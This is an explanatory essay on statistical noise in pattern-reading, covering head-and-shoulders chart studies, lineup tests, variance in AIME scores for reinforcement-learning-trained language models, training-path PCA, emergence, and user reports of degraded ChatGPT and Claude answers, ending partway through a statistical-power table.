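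The formation does affect the market, because people trade on it. Osler found that about 11% more shares than usual changed hands on the day the price crossed the neckline. These trades push the price in the direction chartists expect, but the effect disappears within two weeks. Chartists who watched only the first few days could easily take the movement as proof that the formation had predicted something.

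The record is a little better in currencies. Osler cites earlier work with Chang in which head-and-shoulders trading made money in two of six currencies, the German mark and the Japanese yen, although other charting rules did better.

*Foundations of Technical Analysis* (2000), by Lo, Mamaysky and Wang, is more favourable to charts. Their program smoothed each price series by averaging neighbouring days and searched the result for ten formations. Professional chartists who were shown some of the curves said that the standard amount of smoothing removed too much detail, so the researchers reduced it before they analysed any returns. In a sample of stocks from the New York and American exchanges between 1962 and 1996, the program found 1,611 head-and-shoulders formations, compared with 577 in simulated random walks with the same average return and volatility.

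Real charts therefore contain more of these formations than chance would produce, but volatility clustering may be the reason. The simulated stocks had constant volatility, whereas real stocks have quiet periods in which successive peaks reach similar heights. Rectangles, in which the price moves back and forth between two level lines, should depend on quiet periods more than any other formation does. The program found 1,482 rectangle tops in the real prices and 122 in the simulated ones.

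Lo and colleagues then compared the returns shortly after each formation with returns in general. The two distributions differed significantly for seven of the ten formations on the New York and American exchanges, and for all ten on Nasdaq. Past prices therefore contain some information, which contradicts the strict random walk hypothesis.

The differences were small, though. After a head and shoulders, the average one-day return was 0.038 standard deviations below normal, and after the inverted version it was 0.040 above. Both are in the direction chartists would predict, but each is less than two standard errors from zero. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, 0.04 standard deviations is about eight cents on a $100 share. Some of the other differences were in the spread of returns rather than their average, which a trader can't easily profit from by buying or selling the stock. Lo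 and colleagues warn that their result doesn't necessarily mean chartists can make excess profits.

These findings conflict with Osler's less than they seem to. Osler measured the average profit from a complete trade, while Lo and colleagues looked for any change in the distribution of a single day's returns, which is much easier to find. Jiang, Kelly and Xiu later trained a neural network on images of price charts and found that it could predict future returns to some extent. The network learned from the data which shapes mattered, so its success is evidence that charts contain information but not that the traditional formations capture it. The evidence suggests that past prices have some predictive value, that much of it lies outside the classic shapes, and that a person reading charts by eye will have trouble profiting from it.

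### The lineup

Buja and colleagues proposed the lineup to turn chart reading into a statistical test. A viewer tries to find the real plot among random ones, which can be made by shuffling the data. With 19 random plots, a correct choice is significant at the 5% level if the viewer has not seen the real plot before.

The viewer doesn't have to say in advance what to look for, or explain the choice afterwards. Someone who looks at a chart is in effect checking for more patterns than anyone could list, and a researcher would need that list to correct an ordinary significance test for the number of patterns. In a lineup, the viewer brings the same habits to all 20 plots, so a tendency to see head-and-shoulders formations everywhere gives the real plot no advantage. A researcher can also be the viewer, but only once, because after that the real plot is familiar.

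If five people judge lineups independently and the real data are no different from chance, the probability that at least three pick the real plot is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.1%. The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct picks. Two of the five people could miss the real plot completely and the result would still be much stronger than a single correct choice.

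This calculation assumes that the viewers choose independently, which is doubtful when all five see the same 20 plots. Some random plots are more eye-catching than others. In an example on wages, Buja and colleagues found that several random plots had a dip near the end of the curves that was more striking than the real difference they were looking for. The real plot can also be eye-catching by luck, and then it will attract several viewers. In the extreme case, where everybody always picks the same plot, five correct choices are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability is 5% again. The software package *vinference* therefore treats viewers who share a lineup differently from viewers who each get new random plots.

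Vanderplas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, correct for this by allowing some random plots to attract more attention than others. The correction depends on a parameter *α*, which is small when a few plots attract most of the choices. The probability that three of five viewers pick the real plot by chance rises from 0.1% to about 0.5% when *α* is 1, and to about 3% when *α* is 0.1. Both are below the usual 5% threshold, but 3% is hardly better evidence than one viewer's correct choice. Giving each viewer a fresh set of random plots reduces the problem, though every viewer still sees the same real plot.

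A lineup can detect a pattern that most people miss. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) describes a lineup in which only 12 of 72 viewers picked the real plot, but guessing would produce just 3.6 correct picks on average. The paper gives a probability of 0.0077 for this result. Treating the viewers as independent would give about 0.0002, which is nearly forty times smaller, though the conclusion is the same with either figure.

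Lineups are most useful for patterns that are hard to express as a number. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) cites experiments in which viewers detected a simple relationship between two variables about as reliably as a standard test did. The experimenters still advised using the standard test where one exists. For example, counting heads is an easier way to check whether a coin is fair than showing people charts.

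A standard lineup also has no way for the viewer to answer that none of the plots stands out. Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, argue that this answer is needed to separate two traits, the ability to detect a real difference and the readiness to report one. They reanalysed an experiment in which 59 people looked at groups of four plots. In half the groups one plot came from a different source, and in the rest all four came from the same source. One participant reported a difference in 36 of the 48 groups that had one (75%) and in 15 of the 48 that did not (31%). Long and Kay measure the participant's sensitivity as

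*d*′ = *z*(0.75) − *z*(0.3125) ≈ 0.67 + 0.49 = 1.16,

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who reported differences equally often in both kinds of group would score zero, however often that was.

Two other participants had similar sensitivity for most of the colour schemes, but one was much readier to report a difference. Malkiel's friend might have been like that participant, quick to see a formation but no worse than other chartists at telling real prices from random ones.

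## Reported gains on small mathematics benchmarks

In early 2025 many research groups published new ways of training small language models to solve mathematics problems, and most reported that the trained models scored higher than the ones they had started from. A common test was AIME 2024, the 30 questions from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it and guessing is almost useless. In April 2025 Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested many of these models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* and found that many of the gains were no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the starting model.

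Most of the disputed gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a larger model. Many groups started from R1-Distill, a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on solutions from its much larger model, R1.

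### Repeated runs of one model

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much a score moves when nothing about the model changes. They ran nine models, six with about 1.5 billion weights and three with about 7 billion, 20 times each on AIME 2024. Only the sampling seed differed between runs, so this was a null comparison. They reported a spread across seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points.

They call these figures standard deviations, but 15 points is too high to be one. With 30 independent answers, the standard deviation of a score can't exceed √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 points. The 15 is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Over 20 runs, this gap averages about 3.7 standard deviations, so a 15-point gap would fit a standard deviation of about 4 points.

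Swings of this size are normal on a 30-question test. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so a model that gets two extra questions right by luck seems to have improved by almost 7 points. At a score of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or about 8.4 points.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, June 2025) lists the individual scores from 64 runs of R1-Distill on the same 30 questions. The average was 31.2%, but single runs ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Two of the runs picked at random have a one-in-three chance of differing by at least 10 points. The tenth, eleventh and twelfth runs scored 26.7%, 36.7% and 43.3%, which would look like rapid improvement to anyone who took them for the scores of three successive versions of a model.

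Larger models had lucky runs too. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight version averaged 54.4%, but one of its runs reached 70.0%, just above the 14-billion-weight version's average of 69.2%.

### The best of several runs

A group that runs its new model several times and reports the highest score will usually find a gain even if the training did nothing. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten runs is expected to beat the average by 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points when the standard deviation is 5 points. The expected gap would be 4.2 points for the best of three runs and 9.3 for the best of twenty, so much of the exaggeration comes from the first few runs.

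The runs that Zhu and colleagues published provide a check on this calculation. The first 60, taken in published order, form six batches of ten. The best run in each batch beat its batch's average by between 5.3 and 11.7 points, and by 8.1 points on average. In the first batch, the average was 28.3% and the best run scored 40.0%, so a group that reported only the best run could have announced a gain of almost 12 points without changing the model.

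Malkiel benefited from the same selection effect when he chose one student's chart out of many. In AI research, a group might try ten training settings, test each one once and keep the best. Ten groups might also each test a useless idea, and only the group with the highest score might write it up. If the training settings are useless too, the expected excess is 7.7 points in both cases. A fair comparison would also run the starting model ten times and compare the two averages.

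### Which gains survived the re-test

Hochlehnert and colleagues next re-tested a longer list of models, running each ten times on AIME 2024 and ten times on AIME 2025. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. The table gives the average scores for R1-Distill and seven models that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning, with the standard deviation of single runs in brackets. The other columns divide each model's gain over R1-Distill by the standard error of that gain, which includes only the random variation from sampling answers.

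| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Gain in standard errors | AIME 2025 (%) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7 (4.8) | – | 22.3 (5.2) | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 (6.0) | 0.1 | 21.3 (4.2) | −0.5 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 (7.7) | 0.9 | 22.7 (5.6) | 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 (4.6) | 0.5 | 24.7 (6.5) | 0.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 (5.9) | 1.4 | 24.0 (4.1) | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 (5.5) | 2.6 | 24.0 (6.4) | 0.7 |
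| FastCuRL | 36.3 (4.3) | 3.7 | 27.0 (3.7) | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 (6.6) | 3.2 | 30.3 (4.3) | 3.7 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but these gains almost disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the tests. Luck in sampling may not fully explain the difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the original Open-RS scores as averages of 32 answers per question. If that is right, those scores had a standard error of only about 1 point, and a difference in how the two groups ran the tests is a more likely cause.

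DeepScaleR was the clear exception, gaining about 8 points in both years. STILL-3 and FastCuRL did well on AIME 2024, but their leads shrank on the 2025 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this kind of drop as overfitting, meaning that a method is too closely adapted to one set of questions. FastCuRL's 2025 gain of 2.3 standard errors could still reflect a small real improvement. But if none of the seven models had really improved, there would still be roughly a 7% chance of at least one showing a gain that large.

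One of the paper's graphs is misleading on this point. It shows that the improvements all lie within the range of R1-Distill's single runs, and Hochlehnert and colleagues take this to suggest that the new methods don't significantly outperform R1-Distill. That is a good objection to a score from a single run, but averages of ten runs vary much less. DeepScaleR's average of 37.0% lies within the range too, since 7 of the 64 R1-Distill runs that Zhu and colleagues published scored higher. A reader who relied on the graph would therefore dismiss DeepScaleR's gain, which Hochlehnert and colleagues accept as robust.

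The gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better. OpenThinker-7B scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, while the Qwen model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%. Both gaps are more than 18 points, far too large to be due to sampling luck.

Reinforcement learning also worked on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. For example, SimpleRL-Zoo raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 3.3% to 14.0%. The finding that most reinforcement-learning recipes of early 2025 added little therefore applies mainly to models like R1-Distill, which had already learned from a stronger model's solutions.

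### Question noise and paired comparison

Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the noise from sampling answers, which Wang calls prediction noise. Data noise, which comes from the examiners' choice of questions, remains. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

A score of 30% on AIME 2024 has a total standard error of 8.4 points. If repeated runs on the same questions have a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of questions contributes √(8.4² − 5²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging a thousand runs would not reduce that part of the error, so the model's average on other questions of the same kind would still be uncertain by about 7 points.

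Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of this uncertainty. Wang gives the example of one model that scores 50% on this year's exam and another that scores 60% on last year's. The second may only have had easier questions, but if both sat the same exam, the ten-point difference is stronger evidence. In symbols, the variance of the difference between their marks is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

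The last term is the covariance, which is large when both models tend to get the same questions wrong. In a paired comparison, the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error from these differences.

Suppose model A answers 36 of 120 questions correctly and model B answers 48, a gain of 10 percentage points. An analyst who treats the scores as unrelated gets a standard error of 6.1 points, so the gain isn't significant. Now suppose B got 16 questions right that A got wrong, A got 4 right that B got wrong, and on the other 100 both were right or both were wrong. The paired standard error is then 3.6 points, which puts the gain 2.8 standard errors from zero.

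Even with pairing, a very small test is unreliable. At the same proportions, a 30-question test would give four wins for B and one for A. Five tosses of a fair coin have a three in eight chance of splitting at least that unevenly.

Pairing works best when each model also answers every question several times. On HumanEval, the two methods together reduce the gap needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang finds that either one alone reduces it only to about 8. The combination works well because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so after pairing, most of the remaining noise comes from sampling, which repeated answers can average away.

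A paired standard error applies to the difference between two models' scores, so a leaderboard can't list one beside each model. Calculating it also requires both models' scores on each question, which a published average doesn't include.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

Some differences between scores come from test conditions rather than chance. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the AIME questions that treat diagrams differently, for example by including or omitting the code that draws them, and found that scores changed by up to 3.9 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over several seeds. If a group tests its new model under one set of conditions and copies the old model's score from a paper that used another, the gap between the scores may partly reflect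 the conditions, and extra runs will not remove that effect.

In a 2025 post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argued that most of seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers had reported scores for their starting models that were much too low. One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, gave a Qwen model 49% on MATH-500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. The standard error on 500 problems is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Chandak and colleagues blamed problems such as unsuitable temperatures and programs that failed to find the model's answer in its text. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model.

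A reader objected that a better test might have raised the trained models' scores by as much. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing both models the same way would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader's revised view, which seems right, was that the papers provide too little evidence for their conclusions. This is a weaker claim than saying the conclusions are false. The criticism is not fully independent of the re-test, because Prabhu worked on both.

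*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review from August 2026, describes two further problems. Some AIME 2024 questions appear in models' training text, and some models can complete half of the questions from memory. Training with random rewards can also raise the scores of Qwen models, though not those of the Llama and OLMo families. The review attributes this effect to what Qwen models learned before reinforcement learning. Part of the effect may instead come from the low starting score that Chandak and colleagues criticised in *Spurious Rewards*, the paper best known for the random-reward result. If the effect is real, a Qwen model's gain could pass every significance test without showing that the new method's rewards taught the model anything. Training a second copy of the model with random rewards would be a suitable null comparison.

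### Differences between training runs

Repeated tests of a finished model also can't show how much luck affected its training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their Greek scores changed more with the seed than with the recipe. In August 2026 they published scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% for three seeds. They admit they had been "reporting differences finer than our ruler could resolve", and the first repeat overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

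One of their earlier ideas was to select the training examples with the best-structured reasoning. They tested it by training another model on the same number of randomly chosen examples. The model trained on the selected examples scored 69.5%, and the one trained on random examples scored 69.0%. They had expected selection to raise the score by more than 2 points.

They also calculated how many training runs they would need to detect a real difference nine times out of ten. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would require about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would require about 40, both more than their budget allowed.

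These numbers are rough because three runs are too few to estimate a spread well. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Most of the variation came from the one bad run, which scored 35.6% on logic questions instead of about 55%. The spread also depends on the test. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed and found, on one test, more significant differences than chance would produce, but fewer on another.

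Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept one finding about accuracy. Models that had a second phase of training, which included answers without reasoning, scored 6.9 points lower than those without one. This difference is smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds, but it comes from 15 separately trained models, and shuffling the models' labels produced a difference that large less than one time in a thousand.

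In another case, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a real pattern but misunderstood it at first. All 12 of the fine-tuned models they examined did about 3 points worse on commonsense questions, as though training had made the models forget something. When they asked the same questions in a stricter answer format, the models did 1.7 points better than the starting model. The loss came from how the models gave their answers, so training more models would only have made the wrong explanation look more certain.

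### A gain on 120 problems

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues reported a gain from reinforcement learning that is hard to attribute to chance. Their test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* was much larger, using all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and sampling 16 answers to each. Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, scored 10.00% before reinforcement learning and 19.32% after it.

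With 1,920 answers from each model, the 9.3-point gain has a standard error of at most 1.1 points from randomness in sampling the answers. Ignoring both the pairing and the repeated answers would give a standard error of 4.5 points, and the gain would still be just significant. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 512 answers per problem, the trained model scored 19.77% and the other model 10.26%. The trained model was also ahead in each of the four years, by 5.4 to 13.1 points.

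Reinforcement learning produces many successive versions of a model. To avoid picking one that happened to score well on the test, they chose the version to test by its score on separate problems. They also removed any duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training set.

This result counts against the broader conclusion that gains from reinforcement learning on AIME are just noise, but it doesn't contradict the 2025 re-test, in which reinforcement learning also improved base models. Zhang and colleagues don't report training the 4-billion-weight model again with another seed, so luck in training remains possible. But the same recipe raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 19.77% to 28.32% on the 120 problems and Llama-3.2-3B from 46.15% to 59.27% on MATH-500. Luck is unlikely to explain the gains in all three models, and the Llama result can't come from Qwen models' peculiar response to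 random rewards.

It is less clear what the models gained. The trained 4-billion-weight model usually began its answers with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to begin with the same word, its score rose from 10.00% to 13.23%, about a third of the total gain. They also found that the untrained model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, and the trained model solved 61.4%. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Zhang and colleagues caution that a limited number of attempts can't reveal every problem a model can solve.

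### Changes in practice since 2025

Papers now often average several answers per question to reduce noise. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (December 2025) reports that one model's score on AIME 2024 still had a standard deviation of 2.0 points with eight answers per question. That implies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points for a single run, close to the 5.9 in the runs that Zhu and colleagues published for R1-Distill.

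*Self-ReSET* (May 2026), a paper on safety training, uses the average of 16 answers as its main measure. One model scored 51.9% on AIME 2024 before the training and 52.9% after. If single runs vary by about 6 points, each average has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the one-point rise is little evidence of improvement. The result does support the paper's more modest claim that the training preserved the model's mathematical ability, since a large loss would have been visible.

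Repeating the training is still rare because it takes much longer than repeating the evaluation. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (September 2026), each training run took between 120 and 192 hours, while one evaluation took about eight. The paper samples 16 answers per AIME problem but trains each model with only one seed, so readers can tell how precisely it measured those models, but not whether the same method would work as well a second time.

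AIME 2024 has also become less useful for comparing the strongest models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (September 2025) reports a score of 90% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, which leaves only three questions to gain. It also reports a gain of 50.5 points when Qwen3-4B reasons at length before answering, which is large enough to be credible without a standard error.

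### Reading evaluation logs blind

There seems to be no published study in which AI practitioners read a mix of real and random or shuffled evaluation logs without knowing which were real. The re-tests show that researchers have published gains no larger than the noise, but a researcher could publish such a gain just by trusting a single score. The re-tests don't show how often experienced people would see an improvement in logs that contained none.

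In the closest experiments, reported in *Trust Your Gut* (2024), people recruited online drew conclusions from noisy scatterplots, bar charts and icon arrays. Most participants were probably not experts, and no sample had more than 30 data points. The paper recommends repeating the experiments with practising data scientists and more realistic tools.

The 64 runs of R1-Distill would be good material for testing practitioners. A researcher could present ten of the runs as the results of ten different training methods, mix this set with others in which some methods really had worked, and ask the practitioners which methods were worth pursuing. They would need to have the option of answering "none of them".

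## Trends over time in training runs and deployed models

Training changes a network's weights slightly at every step, so each weight is the running total of its earlier changes, like the price on a student's coin-flip chart. Each change is partly random because the training program calculates it from a small random batch of examples. Researchers sometimes plot the path the weights take. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what such a plot looks like when every step is random.

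### Principal components of a random walk

A network with a million weights moves through a million-dimensional space during training, but a plot can show only two or three dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a way to choose which directions to plot. It treats the weights at each training step as a point and finds the direction in which the points spread out most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance.

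In 2018, Hao Li and colleagues plotted real training runs this way and noted that most of the variance was in the first two components. A reader could easily conclude that training follows a simple path and hardly uses the other dimensions.

A random walk gives the same result. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied walks with many more dimensions than steps, in which two random steps are almost exactly at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two positions is then almost exactly proportional to the number of steps between them. All such walks therefore have nearly the same shape, whatever the random numbers were. In a walk of *n* steps, the position along component *k* at step *t* is proportional to

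(1/*k*) × cos(π*kt*/*n*).

The walk moves smoothly from one end of its range to the other along the first component, and goes out and comes back along the second. Because cos 2*θ* = 2cos²*θ* − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

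The factor 1/*k* appears because a running total favours slow waves. A wave that turns *k* times as often has only 1/*k* as long to build up before it reverses, so it reaches 1/*k* of the height and has 1/*k*² of the variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the share of component *k* is

6/(π²*k*²).

The first component accounts for about 61% of the variance, the second for 15%, and the first twelve together for 95%. By contrast, 1,000 independent random points in the same space would spread their variance almost evenly, with about 0.1% on each component.

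The curves are smooth because PCA fits its directions to the data. Any single coordinate of the walk is as jagged as a share price, but PCA finds the weighted combination of coordinates that varies most, and in that combination the jagged parts of thousands of coordinates cancel out. James Moore and Hasan Ahmed had already warned in 2017, in work on the evolution of influenza viruses, that random walks in many dimensions can appear to have only a few.

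### Comparison with real training runs

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. They recorded the weights at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. The plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was some extra variance along the first component, which bent the ends of the parabola slightly outward.

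The first component explained more of the variance than the 61% expected from a random walk, particularly at the end of training, while the other components roughly followed the random-walk pattern. A random walk with a steady drift would produce this combination, because the first component captures the direction of the drift and the rest behave as if there were none. The evidence of consistent movement is therefore the excess over 61%, not the parabola, which a random walk without drift also produces.

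A simpler model trained on small photographs matched a random walk less well. Its path was more directed at first, but by the middle of training it resembled a random walk with a constant pull towards one point. Such a walk follows the rule *x*ₜ = (1 − *α*)*x*ₜ₋₁ + *ξ*ₜ, where *ξ*ₜ is the random step and *α* is the strength of the pull. Over 1,000 steps, a pull of *α* = 0.0001 barely changes the plots, and they become unrecognisable only at about *α* = 0.1, so someone relying on them could miss a weak pull.

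ResNet-50's training path resembled a random walk when viewed through PCA, but the trained network classified 71% of new images correctly. A path with this shape can still lead to a good network.

### Scores from one checkpoint to the next

Developers often follow a benchmark score across checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much such scores vary near the end of training, when a model improves little from one checkpoint to the next. For models with one billion weights, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints.

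If the checkpoints vary independently, a range of 1.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A developer who reported the best of the 30 would report a score about 0.8 points above the average without any real improvement. The score would also rise three times in a row about once in the series, on average, since four random values are in increasing order one time in 24. Real checkpoints may produce longer runs, because neighbouring ones share almost all their training.

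Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 more models, ten with different starting weights and ten with the data in a different order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more from checkpoint to checkpoint also tended to vary more between these models, with an R-squared of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. A developer can therefore identify noisy benchmarks from a single training run. But the two kinds of noise can be correlated without being the same size. Two training runs could differ by several times the variation within either one, so checkpoints alone can't show whether a gap between two training methods is real.

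Low noise alone doesn't make a benchmark useful. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, scores are steady, but different models score almost the same. Heineman and colleagues compared small models trained on different collections of text and measured how often the collection that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. Across benchmarks, neither the noise nor the spread between models' scores predicted this rate well, but the ratio of spread to noise did much better, with an R-squared of 0.63. Averaging several checkpoints to reduce the noise also improved predictions about the large models.

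### Sudden jumps in ability

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, which researchers call emergence. The usual chart has one training run at each size, so a jump could come from the model's size or its random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training small networks with hundreds of seeds at each size. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

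At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others did badly, and few were in between. As the networks grew, the proportion of successes rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. A chart with one network per size would probably show a jump too, although the chance of success had changed only a little.

For example, suppose that networks of five successive sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of success, and that a failure scores 0 and a success scores 90. The average score rises evenly from 9 to 81. But if a researcher trains only one network at each size, there is a 57% chance that the scores make a single jump from 0 to 90, at any of four places. In another 41% of cases, the score falls back to 0 at least once after a success, which might look like a loss of ability.

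In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced a chart with a sharp jump and another produced an almost straight line, with the same data and training settings. Using the same seed at every network size doesn't solve the problem, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

The jumps are still real for the individual networks. Zhao and colleagues found two separate groups even after they replaced the pass-or-fail mark with a continuous measure of error. This counts against the common sceptical argument that the jumps come from strict marking, in which an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. A single jump can't establish the size a network needs to learn the skill. Successful networks first appeared at a much smaller size, with three layers or two attention heads (parallel units) per layer. That threshold was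 abrupt and wasn't due to the random seed.

The evidence for language models is less direct, because training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models, randomized the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further with 80 seeds per condition. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the smaller model, which has half a billion weights, scored almost zero. When they made up 10%, one group of copies scored near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When they made up more than 20%, all the copies scored around the guessing level or higher.

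The jump from zero to 25% mostly reflects whether a model gives its answer in the required form, since a model that always names one of the four options gets a quarter right by luck. The experiment supports the claim that seeds can create sudden jumps in language models, but it doesn't show how many published jumps in large models arose this way.

### The December test of GPT-4 Turbo

People who use a finished model can't compare checkpoints or seeds, so they compare this week's answers with their memory of earlier ones. In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, as Semafor reported, and said the change was unintentional and that it was looking into a fix. Science Times (2023) describes one user's suggestion that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December.

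Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested this idea on 11 December. He collected 477 answers from GPT-4 Turbo to the same programming task with a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that set the date in May, and another 477 with one that set it in December. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less. A *t*-test, which compares the difference between two averages with its standard error, put the probability of a gap that large arising by chance below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

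Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that a *t*-test was invalid because the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow a normal distribution. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. CIO Dive reported that some other users had trouble reproducing Lynch's result.

The objection about the distribution is weaker than it sounds. With 477 answers in each group, the averages will be close to normally distributed even if the individual lengths are not, unless a few answers are extremely long. The failure to reproduce the result is more serious, but how serious it is depends on how many answers the re-test used. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 for a single answer, so a re-test with 50 answers per month would miss a true difference of 212 about six times in ten. Detecting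 that difference four times in five would take about 140 answers per month.

Sampling luck is also an unlikely explanation for Lynch's result. If a thousand people had each tested a different false theory about ChatGPT, the chance that any of them would get a p-value as low as his by luck would be about one in 4,000. A flaw in the procedure is more plausible. Lynch doesn't say in his post whether he alternated the May and December requests. If he sent all of one group first, a change in OpenAI's servers between the two batches could have produced the difference.

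Even a reproducible difference would not prove that the model imitates tired workers. Changing any word in a prompt can alter the answers, and Lynch compared only two months on one task. A better null comparison would include the other ten months and two separate batches of May requests. If April and May also differed by 200, December would not be unusual. Lynch's result alone is weak evidence for the winter theory and doesn't settle whether the users' complaints were justified.

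### Bugs that Claude's evaluations missed

A later set of complaints turned out to have a real cause. In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers from Anthropic's model Claude. The company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that the investigation uncovered.

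The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests to servers meant for very long inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

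The second bug occasionally gave high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third was in the software that selects the most probable next words, and it sometimes discarded the most probable one. Whether this bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same request could work once and fail the next time.

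Anthropic writes that the combined effect of the three causes "looked like random, inconsistent degradation", the reverse of Malkiel's experiment, in which random tosses looked as if they had a cause. The effects also differed from user to user, because someone whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have later ones sent there too. One person could therefore get a series of poor answers while a colleague saw nothing unusual, and both of their reports would be accurate.

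Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported. The company blames this partly on Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes and partly on its own overreliance on "noisy evaluations". Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The last of the bugs was not under control until mid-September, and the public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September.

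### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose that a tester compares a new score with an earlier one and raises the alarm if it has fallen by more than 1.645 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the true fall is *δ* and the standard error of the difference is *SE*, then

power ≈ Φ(*δ*/*SE* − 1.645),

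where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. A large fall or a small standard error makes the power high. When the fall is tiny, the power is hardly above the 5% rate of false alarms.

Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the answers to misdirected requests were. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of test questions correctly and the first bug reduces this to 60% on the requests it affects. The table shows the power of a comparison between two runs of 1,000 questions each, and the number of questions per run needed for a power of 80%.

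| Share of requests affected | Fall in score (points) | Power with 1,000 questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
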